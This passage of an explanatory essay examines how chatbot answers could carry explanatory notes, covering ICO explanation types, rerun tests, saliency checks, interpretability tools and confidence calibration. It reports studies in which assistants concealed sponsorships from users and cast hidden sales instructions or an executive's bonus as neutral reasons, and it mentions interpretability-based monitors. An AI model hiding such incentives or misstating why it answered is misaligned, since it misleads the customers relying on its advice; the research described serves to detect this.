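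Inspectors also have to look at the text the customer sees. Maier and colleagues used a language model to judge whether assistants had disclosed a sponsorship. In an early version of their test, the judge could also read the assistants' hidden reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original experiment.

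### The regulator's six types

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a different list. Its guidance for organisations that use AI to help make decisions about people, *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation. The last column applies them to the invented mortgage.

| ICO type | What it covers | What the customer might learn |
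|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to the decision | Which factors counted most towards the fixed rate |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | How to reach the bank's mortgage team |
| Data | What data the system used, and from where | That it used the €1,100 limit and this morning's rates |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats people equitably | Whether a similar customer of another ethnicity would get the same advice |
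| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the assistant miscalculates payments |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | What the choice would mean if rates fell or the customer moved |

The ICO divides each type into process-based explanations, which concern how an organisation designed and runs its system, and outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular decision. Annotations on a single answer can supply only the outcome-based part. A bank would have to publish the process-based part separately, for example in a document about the assistant as a whole.

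The most important thing missing from the four annotation types is a person to contact. A customer who learns that a sales instruction shaped the advice may want to complain, but the mortgage record doesn't include any information on how to do so. The four types also don't cover whether customers are treated equally. Someone who sees only their own answer cannot know that a poorer or richer customer would have got different advice, as happened with the sponsored flights. The ICO suggests comparing the outcome with what a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have received, and a bank could report the result in a fifth note. Data sources would be easy to add too.

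The ICO's list has no type for how the system understood the request, probably because it mainly concerns decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. A loan application form leaves much less room for interpretation than a question to a chatbot. The list also splits cautions between two types, with uncertainty about a result under "safety and performance" and the consequences of relying on it under "impact".

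More seriously for the mortgage customer, the ICO does not separate supporting reasons from causes. Its rationale type covers both how the system reached an outcome and how the system's logic provides supporting evidence for it. According to the guidance, the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected. The ICO does ask organisations to identify the most significant factors, which on a fair reading include the bank's instruction. But a bank could cite only the customer's budget and the risk of rising rates, and its rationale explanation would look complete. Separate fields for justification and cause would make the omission visible, because the causal field would be empty or wrong.

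### Two samples that do not fit one type

Petrocchi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that reports 85% confidence in its information and adds that it gave this answer "because it has the highest certainty score among available options". They classify this as a cautionary explanation, but it contains three claims: that the answer has an 85% chance of being right, that no alternative scored higher, and that the system chose the answer for that reason.

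Each of these can be true without the others. A chatbot might state its confidence accurately and still have chosen the answer because its operator told it to. The claim about why the answer was chosen is likely to be false of the system that Petrocchi and colleagues describe. Their algorithm lists the alternatives only after the model has answered, so the system cannot have chosen the answer by comparing it with that list. The claim would be true of software that generated several answers, scored them and displayed the one with the highest score. Someone could test this by changing the scores so that a different answer ranked highest and checking whether the software displayed that answer instead.

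For advice, it is not even clear what the 85% would measure. A chatbot's statement about the length of a river is right or wrong, but there is no agreed standard for whether "Take the fixed rate" is correct. The fixed rate may turn out cheaper for the customer and still have been a reckless choice, or the other way round. A bank that put "confidence 85%" under the recommendation would make it seem more precise than it is. The record in the table avoids this by warning about particular gaps in the assistant's knowledge.

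Petrocchi and colleagues call the homework tutor's friendly paraphrase of its rule both justificatory and precautionary. The paraphrase works as a justification, since pupils usually learn more by solving problems themselves, but it is not a causal note because it leaves out the instruction.

Like the laptop shop, the bank could describe its sales rule in flattering terms, such as "We like to help our customers enjoy predictable payments." *Loyalty Capture* found a more open version of this, in which models stated the executive's bonus outright but presented that private interest as a business reason for the recommendation.

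One way to expose a paraphrase that flatters a rule is to find a case where the two lead to different answers. A customer with large savings who wants to repay the loan within two years has little use for predictable payments. If the assistant still recommends the fixed rate, the paraphrase has left out an important part of the rule. The tutor's paraphrase would not pass this test perfectly either. If the aim is for pupils to work problems out themselves, a pupil who has already solved one might expect help checking the result, but a strict rule against giving solutions would still block it. The bank's omission is more serious because its customer could lose €4,000, while the pupil loses only a few minutes.

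### Which notes can an outsider check?

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which moved someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The normative reason for the tax may be that it will reduce obesity in children, while the government's motivating reason may be that some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A doctor could check the effect on obesity without knowing about the shares, and proof of the shareholdings would not show that the tax was bad for children.

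The same entry describes a third kind, the explanatory reason, which explains an action but need not justify it or have been anyone's motive. A causal annotation only has to give a reason of this kind. The bank's instruction can explain the recommendation even if the assistant has no motives.

Justificatory notes give normative reasons, so a reader can check them without knowing how the model works. The mortgage customer needs only the loan terms, a calculator and their own plans, which may include facts the assistant did not have. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's reasons depend on what they know. In a standard example, someone reasonably mistakes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic, and some philosophers hold that this belief gives them a reason to drink it. Customers checking a note should go by the facts. If they intend to move in two years, the exit charge counts against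 the fixed rate whether or not they mentioned the move.

*Justifiability and AI* relies on this advantage to argue that a justification can be enough. It compares assessing an AI decision to hearing an appeal in an American federal court. The appeals judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and generally does not ask what privately moved that judge. Different judges can reach the same decision in different ways, and even the judge who made it may not know what really caused it.

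The comparison supports justificatory notes in general, but it is weaker where the operator has something to sell. *Justifiability and AI* concedes that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, and a hidden sales instruction is more like a bribe than like a judge's unconscious leanings. The article also holds that justifications, unlike the outputs of common explanation software, are not automated, whereas Petrocchi and colleagues propose to have software write one under every answer.

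Automation makes it easy to supply true reasons for whichever answer the operator prefers. If the bank had wanted to sell variable-rate loans, its assistant could have justified them by saying, also truthfully, that the variable rate costs €65 a month less today. A reader who checks a justificatory note can tell whether the reason is good, but not whether the assistant would have found an equally good reason for the opposite advice.

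The other types are harder to check from outside. Customers can test an informative note by rewording their question and asking again several times. Checking a confidence score requires a record of many past answers and whether they proved correct. To test the causal note about the bank's instruction, the bank or an auditor would need access to the system prompt. Only a causal note about the model's internal processing would require looking inside the model.

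## How could annotations be produced without asking the model?

A chatbot's operators can explain its answers without asking it. They can check records of what the model received, run it again with something removed, or measure its internal activity. Petrocchi and colleagues base their algorithm largely on internal measurements, which are the hardest of the three to get.

### The algorithm, step by step

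The proposal's Algorithm 1 is a 26-line outline of a program. For the student's laptop question, it would work as follows:

1. The software sends the question to the model and receives an answer, together with the model's "state".
2. It loads the list of annotation types.
3. It gathers six kinds of information about the answer into one record.
4. It passes the whole record to a separate module for each type that the settings allow. Each module writes a short text, and the software joins the texts together.
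5. It saves the record in a log.
6. It attaches the explanation to the answer and shows both to the student.

The first step requires more access to the model than most businesses can get. The outline doesn't define the state, but later steps need the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as they process text. Some also need its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Anyone who runs an open model such as LLaMA on their own computers has both. Petrocchi and colleagues also plan to use GPT-4 and Claude through their makers' interfaces, which return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations or weights. A business that uses Claude this way could not run the step as written, although Anthropic could.

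| Input | What it is | Can software compute it for a large model? | Can a business get it through a closed model's interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A score for each token of the question, estimating how much the answer depends on it | Yes, with the weights, but at a high cost for the largest models | No |
| Embedding clusters | Groups of words or passages with similar meanings | Yes, cheaply | Yes, by running the text through a separate embedding model |
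| Confidence | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right | Yes, by several methods of varying reliability | Partly, from token probabilities or repeated answers |
| Activated rules | The rules that shaped the answer | No, because the network keeps no such list | No, but the business has its own system prompt |
| Alternatives | Other answers the model might have given | Yes, by generating more answers | Yes, for the price of extra calls |
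| User profile | Stored facts about the user | It only needs a database lookup | It comes from the business's own database |

Some of these inputs would be less informative than they sound. The function that lists alternatives receives only the finished answer, without the question or the model's probabilities. Given "Buy the Model B", it could list other laptops but could not identify the Model A as a close second.

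The user profile has a similar weakness. The software fetches it after the model has answered, so it cannot have affected the answer unless the business also put it in the prompt. A model's inferences about the user from the conversation can affect the answer, but a customer database doesn't contain them. For example, models recommended the sponsored flights more often to travellers who seemed well-off.

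### No list of rules to read

The line that fetches "activated rules" would suit an expert system or a decision tree (which sorts each case through a series of tests), because software can print the rules that either one applied. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that someone could also print every weight and activation in a neural network. This would in a sense explain the answer completely, but nobody could understand or use the result. At 5,000 numbers to a page, 100 billion weights would fill 20 million pages.

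Recent research suggests that a model's individual parts may be easier to understand than many people expected. *I Can See Everything* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function. Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even if every neuron's function were known, software would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce one laptop recommendation.

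Petrocchi and colleagues may mainly have the operator's instructions in mind, since their sample sentence for this input mentions "system constraints". The operator can copy those instructions from its own files. Many products also run ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain topics, and that software can log which of its rules it applied. The system prompt is weaker evidence, because it shows that the shop told the chatbot to put overstocked models first, but not that the instruction changed this recommendation.

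### Records

Records are easy to keep and require no access to the model's internals. If a chatbot searches documents or calls other software, such as a price database, the operator can save each request and its result. The laptop chatbot's warning that it had not checked today's price could come from such a log. The operator should also save the exact system prompt behind each answer, because businesses revise their instructions and the current version may differ from last month's.

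*Stop Guessing, Start Grounding* (Kleinhans, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an early prototype that shows such records to its users. The prototype, an assistant called freeda, helps people find research data held by universities around Frankfurt. It stores facts as a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by labelled links. In the paper's example, a user asks which botanical collections exist at Goethe University. Below the answer, freeda shows the path it followed from the university to its library, and from the library's biological collections to one named after Louise von Panhuys. It also gives a confidence score of 0.93 and the date 1 March 2026.

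The path documents only the search, although Kleinhans and colleagues describe it as the one that produced the answer. A language model then writes the answer, and the path doesn't show how the model used what the search found. In the example, the answer also covers a collection of German botanical journals, but the path leads only to von Panhuys, so a reader could not learn from it how the journals got into the answer.

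The score is based on the "coverage and consistency of supporting graph nodes", which presumably means how much of the graph backs the answer and how well those entries agree. Kleinhans and colleagues give no formula and have not yet evaluated the system, so nobody knows whether 93 of every 100 answers with this score are right. The date is easy to misread because it records when freeda indexed the source, so a ten-year-old catalogue page could carry yesterday's date.

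The path is still useful for finding mistakes. It gives the collection's "temporal coverage" as 1763–1844. Those are the years of von Panhuys's birth and death, so they are unlikely to be the dates of her botanical drawings. A reader who sees this entry can follow freeda's link to the source to check it.

### Reruns

The operator can test whether something in the record affected the answer by removing it and asking again. The shop might test five possible influences on its chatbot: the stock instruction, a specification sheet, a magazine review, a promotional page and the student's mention of university. Asking ten times without each one takes 50 extra calls to the model. The shop also needs about ten runs with everything in place, because the chatbot's answers vary.

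Ten runs per condition can reliably detect only large effects. If the chatbot recommends the Model B in nine of ten runs with the review and six of ten without it, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 30% of the time if the review made no difference. The invented mortgage assistant's result, 19 of 20 runs with the bank's instruction and 8 of 20 without it, would appear by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

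Removing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. The review and the promotional page might each be enough to make the chatbot recommend the Model B. If the shop removes each one in turn, leaving the other in place, the recommendation stays the same, and the shop would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of calls rises quickly. Five factors that can each be present or absent make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 320 calls at ten runs each. Ten factors make 1,024 combinations and 10,240 calls. Few shops would pay for hundreds of calls to explain one recommendation. They could test a sample of typical questions in advance, but then they could claim in the note only that the instruction usually has this effect, not that it changed this student's answer.

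*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that reduces the number of combinations to test in systems that retrieve documents before answering. The user chooses a condition, such as "the answer recommends the Model B". The tool then looks for sets of documents that always lead to an answer meeting that condition, whichever other retrieved documents are present. It reports only minimal sets, which contain no smaller set with the same effect.

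RUBEN starts its search with the full set of documents and moves to smaller sets. A set can form a rule only if every larger set containing it also meets the condition. So if a set fails, RUBEN can skip all the smaller sets inside it.

Suppose the laptop chatbot retrieves the specification sheet, the review and the promotional page, and recommends the Model B only when the promotional page is present. RUBEN tests all three documents together and then each pair. The sheet and the review together don't produce the recommendation, so RUBEN can skip the sheet alone, the review alone and the case with no documents. It then tests the promotional page alone and finds the rule after five calls instead of eight.

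If the review and the promotional page were each enough on its own to produce the answer, RUBEN would report two rules, one for each document. It would find the causes that removing documents one at a time missed, but it would need seven of the eight possible calls. RUBEN saves the fewest calls when most combinations lead to the same answer.

Randomness is a bigger problem for this method. Rorseth and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may differ between searches because a model's answers vary. One unusual answer early in the search could make RUBEN discard a valid rule and every smaller set beneath it. Running each test ten times would reduce this risk but require ten times as many model calls.

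Other methods give each document an influence score. Rorseth and colleagues cite ContextCite, published in 2024, as an example, and warn that such scores are approximate and may be inconsistent. The scores also cannot easily show that either of two documents would have been enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* makes a related criticism of tests that remove parts of an input. These tests commonly assume that each part contributes independently, which the paper argues is not true for language models.

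The same paper gives reasons to be careful even with a single removal. Deleting just a comma can change a model's output, and an unnatural gap in the text may make the model refuse to answer. The shop could check for this by deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, in separate runs. If that changed the recommendation just as often, the test would not show that the stock instruction had any particular influence.

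### Citations

A citation under an answer can mean that the document supports a claim or that the model used the document to make the claim. Readers can open the document to check whether it supports the claim. But Rorseth and colleagues point out that once the documents are in the prompt, it is difficult to tell which of them the model used.

The laptop chatbot might give the Model B's battery life as 14 hours and cite the manufacturer's specification sheet. If the sheet gives that figure, the citation supports the claim, but the model could have taken the number from the promotional page, or learned it in training, and cited the more respectable source. This hardly matters to a student who only wants to know the battery life. It matters more to someone investigating why the chatbot got a number wrong, since correcting a document the model did not use would not fix the problem.

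The promotional page might instead have moved the Model B to the top of the chatbot's list without supplying any fact in the answer. Every citation could then be accurate even though none mentioned the document that determined the recommendation. A high score for citation accuracy would not reveal this omission, so a causal note needs evidence of which documents the model actually used.

Changing a document can provide better evidence than removing it. If the shop deletes the specification sheet and the chatbot still says 14 hours, the model may have found the figure elsewhere, but it may still have relied on the sheet when it was available. If the shop instead changes 14 to 11 in the sheet and the chatbot then says 11, the sheet determined the answer. This works for specific facts, but such a change is harder to design for a source that influenced only the tone or the order of the recommendations.

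### Inside the model

When a model favours a brand that neither the operator nor any document mentions, changing the prompt cannot show why. The preference may come from training, and tracing its source may require training records or measurements of the model's internal activity.

Saliency maps, one of the older kinds of internal measurement, score each part of the input by how much it affects the output. The simplest use the gradient, which describes how much the output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. For a toy model whose output is 3x + 0.5y, the gradient is 3 for x and 0.5 for y, so x gets the higher score. A language model chooses one token at a time, so a 200-token answer would produce 200 maps, which the software would have to combine. The gradient also measures the effect of slightly changing the numbers that represent a word, not the effect of replacing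 the word with another. A high score for "university" would therefore not show what the chatbot would have recommended to a student who wrote "film school".

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so maps that explained their decisions should have changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test.

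Two other methods gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each part counted for or against the answer, were no longer related to the original ones. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network, and some looked strikingly similar. People could easily have taken a traced outline of a bird as evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

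In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the label.

Later work made it less clear which methods pass the weight test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task and the data. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Both papers studied image models, so their results don't show which method would work best for a chatbot. But the earlier result still shows that looking plausible is poor evidence that a map is faithful.

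Developers could apply the same kind of check to explanatory metadata by keeping the question and answer fixed, randomising the model's weights and generating the notes again. A causal note about the model's processing should change, while a justificatory note about how heavy the laptop is should stay the same because it describes the laptop. Notes based on the proposal's embedding clusters would probably fail the check, because the clusters don't depend on the model's state.

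Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues that newer methods have the same problem, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can name. Adebayo cites research in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Adebayo proposes building models that are interpretable from the start. Adebayo's company, Guide Labs, has released Steerling-8B, which divides each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts chosen in advance, another 100,000 or so discovered in training, and a remainder. The company says it can also trace outputs to training documents.

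A model like this comes closer to providing the proposal's "activated rules", although it lists concepts with numerical contributions rather than rules. This one has only 8 billion parameters, and a business would have to replace its existing model to use it.

### Turning activations into text

Circuit tracing, the method that revealed how Claude added 36 and 59, took researchers hours to apply to a short prompt in 2025. Anthropic has since developed tools whose output is quicker to read because it is in words. The Jacobian lens picks out words that a model represents internally, whether or not it writes them. The Decoder reported in *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026) that when researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about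 the capital, language, continent and currency.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the readings alone because they show that the representation affected the answer. In an informal research note in the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved lens that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

A second tool describes activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study, one of them shortened. One copy receives an activation and describes it in English. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*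 explains that this indirect method is necessary because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can't be checked directly.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstruction no better than the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out some of the information. A high score also doesn't prove that a description is true. Training rewards a description only for how well the other copy can reconstruct the numbers from it, not directly for being true or readable.

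The descriptions are readable but contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes are usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

They also edited descriptions to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. In the rhyme about the rabbit, they replaced references to a rabbit with ones to a mouse, converted the edited description back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activity. At a suitable strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The adjustment worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A note based on such a description would therefore have some causal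 support, but much less than the word "because" suggests.

One investigation combined internal readings with reruns and records. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian. One message mentioned vodka, which might have explained the mistake, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. A user could not have found this cause by rewording the question, and the descriptions alone would not have established it.

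Similar readings might show what a chatbot has assumed about a customer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool can describe traits such as gender or occupation when a model could infer them from the conversation. Before telling a traveller that their apparent wealth had changed a flight recommendation, the operator would still need to alter the model's representation of that wealth, or the clues to it in the conversation, and check whether the assistant chose a different flight.

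*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks, which has proved difficult, and towards work with nearer safety benefits. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

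A monitor can be useful despite frequent mistakes if a specialist investigates what it flags. A shopper reading a note under an answer has no specialist to consult, so a causal annotation needs better evidence than a monitoring alert. Pressure to use these tools is also growing, because written reasoning can contribute less to an explanation when a model works out more of the answer silently. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

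### Turning evidence into notes

A person or program still has to write the notes. Petrocchi and colleagues pass the collected data to modules that produce sentences, and they plan to coordinate the process with software for building agents on top of language models. If a language model writes the sentences, it can introduce errors even when the evidence is sound.

*From Plausible to Actionable* supports using language models to make technical explanations accessible to ordinary readers. But it also cites work by Serafim and colleagues from 2025, which found that such models can over-interpret the evidence, leave out causes or invent them. The laptop chatbot's evidence might look like this:

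- The word "university" has the highest saliency score.
- The chatbot recommended the Model B in nine of ten runs with the stock instruction and two of ten without it.
- The log contains no price check.

A language model could turn the first item into "Because you are going to university, the chatbot looked for a light laptop." The score shows only that the word mattered, so the language model would be making up how it mattered. Sheh and Monteath also distinguish knowing which features a system used from knowing how it used them, and they place saliency maps among the methods that show only which features were used.

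The model, like the shop, could also describe the stock rule too favorably, by writing "This recommendation reflects your needs and current availability." Each module in the proposal receives the whole record, so even the module that covers causes could mix the instruction with more flattering reasons.

*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends restricting the prompt, requiring a structured output and checking the text afterwards. The strictest version would use a fixed sentence for causal notes: "The chatbot recommended [product] in [number] of [number] runs with [factor] and in [number] of [number] without it." Ordinary software can fill in the blanks, so the note can't include an invented motive. The sentence is stiff, and it covers only tests planned in advance. It would also work poorly for justificatory notes, because the reasons for buying a laptop differ from those for choosing a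 mortgage.

The notes could also include the source of their evidence. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell an explanation based on the actual decision process from one constructed afterwards. A short label such as "from 20 test runs" or "from the chatbot's activity log" would help readers judge a note.

For freely written notes, developers could borrow the reconstruction idea from natural language autoencoders. A second model would read only the finished note and list the factors that had changed the answer, and by how much. Software would then compare this list with the original evidence and reject the note if the list added or omitted a cause. The second model might make mistakes, so someone would have to test it on notes with known errors. Even a perfect comparison would cover only what the operator had chosen to measure, so if the shop had never tested its stock instruction,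 a note that left it out would pass.

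## Can a stated confidence or warning be trusted?

Some precautionary notes give a percentage, like the "85%" and "only 62%" in the samples from Petrocchi and colleagues. Their algorithm gets the number from a function called ComputeConfidence, which they don't define. Developers could write that function in several ways, which can produce widely different percentages for the same answer.

### What "85% confident" could mean

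Suppose the laptop shop's chatbot tells the student that the Model B's battery lasts "14 hours", and the shop's engineers measure the chatbot's confidence in four ways.

| Kind of confidence | How to get it | Result for "14 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer | 70% |
| Agreement | Ask the question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears | 90% |
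| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's activations, using answers known to be right or wrong, then apply it to this answer | 60% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number | 95% |

An answer's token probability is usually the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). If the model gave "14" a probability of 0.50 and "hours" 0.98, the result is √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. Most of the other 0.50 for the first word may have gone to "fourteen", which is the same answer in another form. Nine of ten runs can therefore agree on the battery life even when the token probability is only 70%.

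Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only what came before it. The average token probability was 15% after little more than the bare question and 73% after the full prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed which looked better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

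*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models work out their stated confidence scores while they answer, and that these scores draw on more than token probabilities. The scores may still have little to do with accuracy. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for models to rate, the models gave plausible wrong answers almost as much confidence as correct ones.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared stated confidence with probes of internal activity in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's reading had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. The pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction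 and 0 no relationship). Miao and Ungar conclude that these models have useful information about their own accuracy but fail to report it. Larger models, which they did not test, may differ.

A confidence note should therefore describe how the confidence was measured. "The chatbot gave this battery life in nine of ten runs" is clearer than "90% confident", and readers are less likely to mistake it for a 90% chance that the answer is right.

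### Calibration

The usual measure of how well confidence matches the share of right answers is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a chatbot labels 100 answers 85% and another 100 answers 60%.

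| Label | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 70 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is (15 + 5) ÷ 2 = 10 points. The chatbot is overconfident in both groups.

Of the 200 answers, 125 are right, or 62.5%. If the chatbot labelled every answer 62.5%, its ECE would fall to zero, but the labels would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. Although the original labels were inaccurate, they separated a group that was 70% right from one that was 55% right.

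This second quality is discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The original labels score 0.58 and the uniform label scores 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough records, the shop could replace "85%" with "70%" and "60%" with "55%", which would remove the calibration error without changing the order of the answers. But the correction would hold only for questions similar to those in the records. If the 85% group mixed easy questions about screen size with hard ones about software compatibility, the new 70% label could be too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

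### Stated confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and wrote its chance of being right.

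Besides ECE, the test uses the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875.

| | Answers right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 9 points | 0.103 |
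| Human volunteer | 71% | 5 points | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 7 points | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 20 points | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34 points | 0.367 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had worse Brier scores than the random guesser, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than two-thirds of the questions right. Flash-Lite was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did much worse, so a business can't assume an upgrade will improve its confidence notes.

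Calibration also depends on the questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions, chosen partly because leading models got them wrong. When it came out, models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points on a related measure. By August 2025, the most accurate entry was right 25% of the time, with an error of 50 points. A model that always states 90% confidence would be off by 85 points on an exam where it gets 5% right, but by only 10 points on one where it gets 80% right. A low calibration error on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a mortgage assistant is well calibrated.

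Small models' stated confidence may be useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeating a question and comparing the answers avoids relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence, but the model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by participants in a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the results. The answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results.

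The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate on the same questions. When it reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time. These are 2025 models, but Ding found similar overconfidence in newer Claude models in a smaller exploratory test. Some GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so asking a second company's model is only a partial check.

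Agreement across runs can also mislead when the output is advice. The laptop chatbot recommended the Model B in nine of ten runs, largely because every run included the stock instruction. A label of "90% agreement" would be accurate, but it would make a biased recommendation look dependable.

Combining methods may improve calibration. Ding used 50 science questions to compare agreement, stated confidence and the probability that GPT-4.1 mini assigned to its answer being true. None was clearly best at separating right answers from wrong ones. A score that combined the three rankings had an expected calibration error of 13 points, compared with 30 or more for each method alone, but 50 questions are too few to be conclusive.

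### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train models to state better numbers by using the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Changing the stated confidence doesn't affect the last term, so the model's expected penalty is lowest when it states *p* = *q*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%. Training with this penalty therefore discourages exaggeration, unlike training that rewards only right answers or confident-sounding prose.

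This training needs questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and trivia but rare for advice. It can also fail for less obvious reasons. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its agreement rate as its confidence. The planned experiment failed, and the training worked only after the researchers made a change that wasn't in their original plan.

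Miao and Ungar corrected models' stated confidence without retraining them. They used a probe to estimate the chance that an answer was right, then adjusted the model's activations to move its stated confidence towards that estimate. On competition mathematics, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 15 to 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35 to 3 for Mistral 7B and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

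The method requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers averaged 50 confidence statements per question, which would take a lot of computation to repeat for every chatbot answer. One of their findings takes less computation to apply. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal signals for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposing directions when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, but were weakly aligned when it only rated its confidence. A developer could therefore try asking for the confidence rating in a separate call.

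### One number for a long answer

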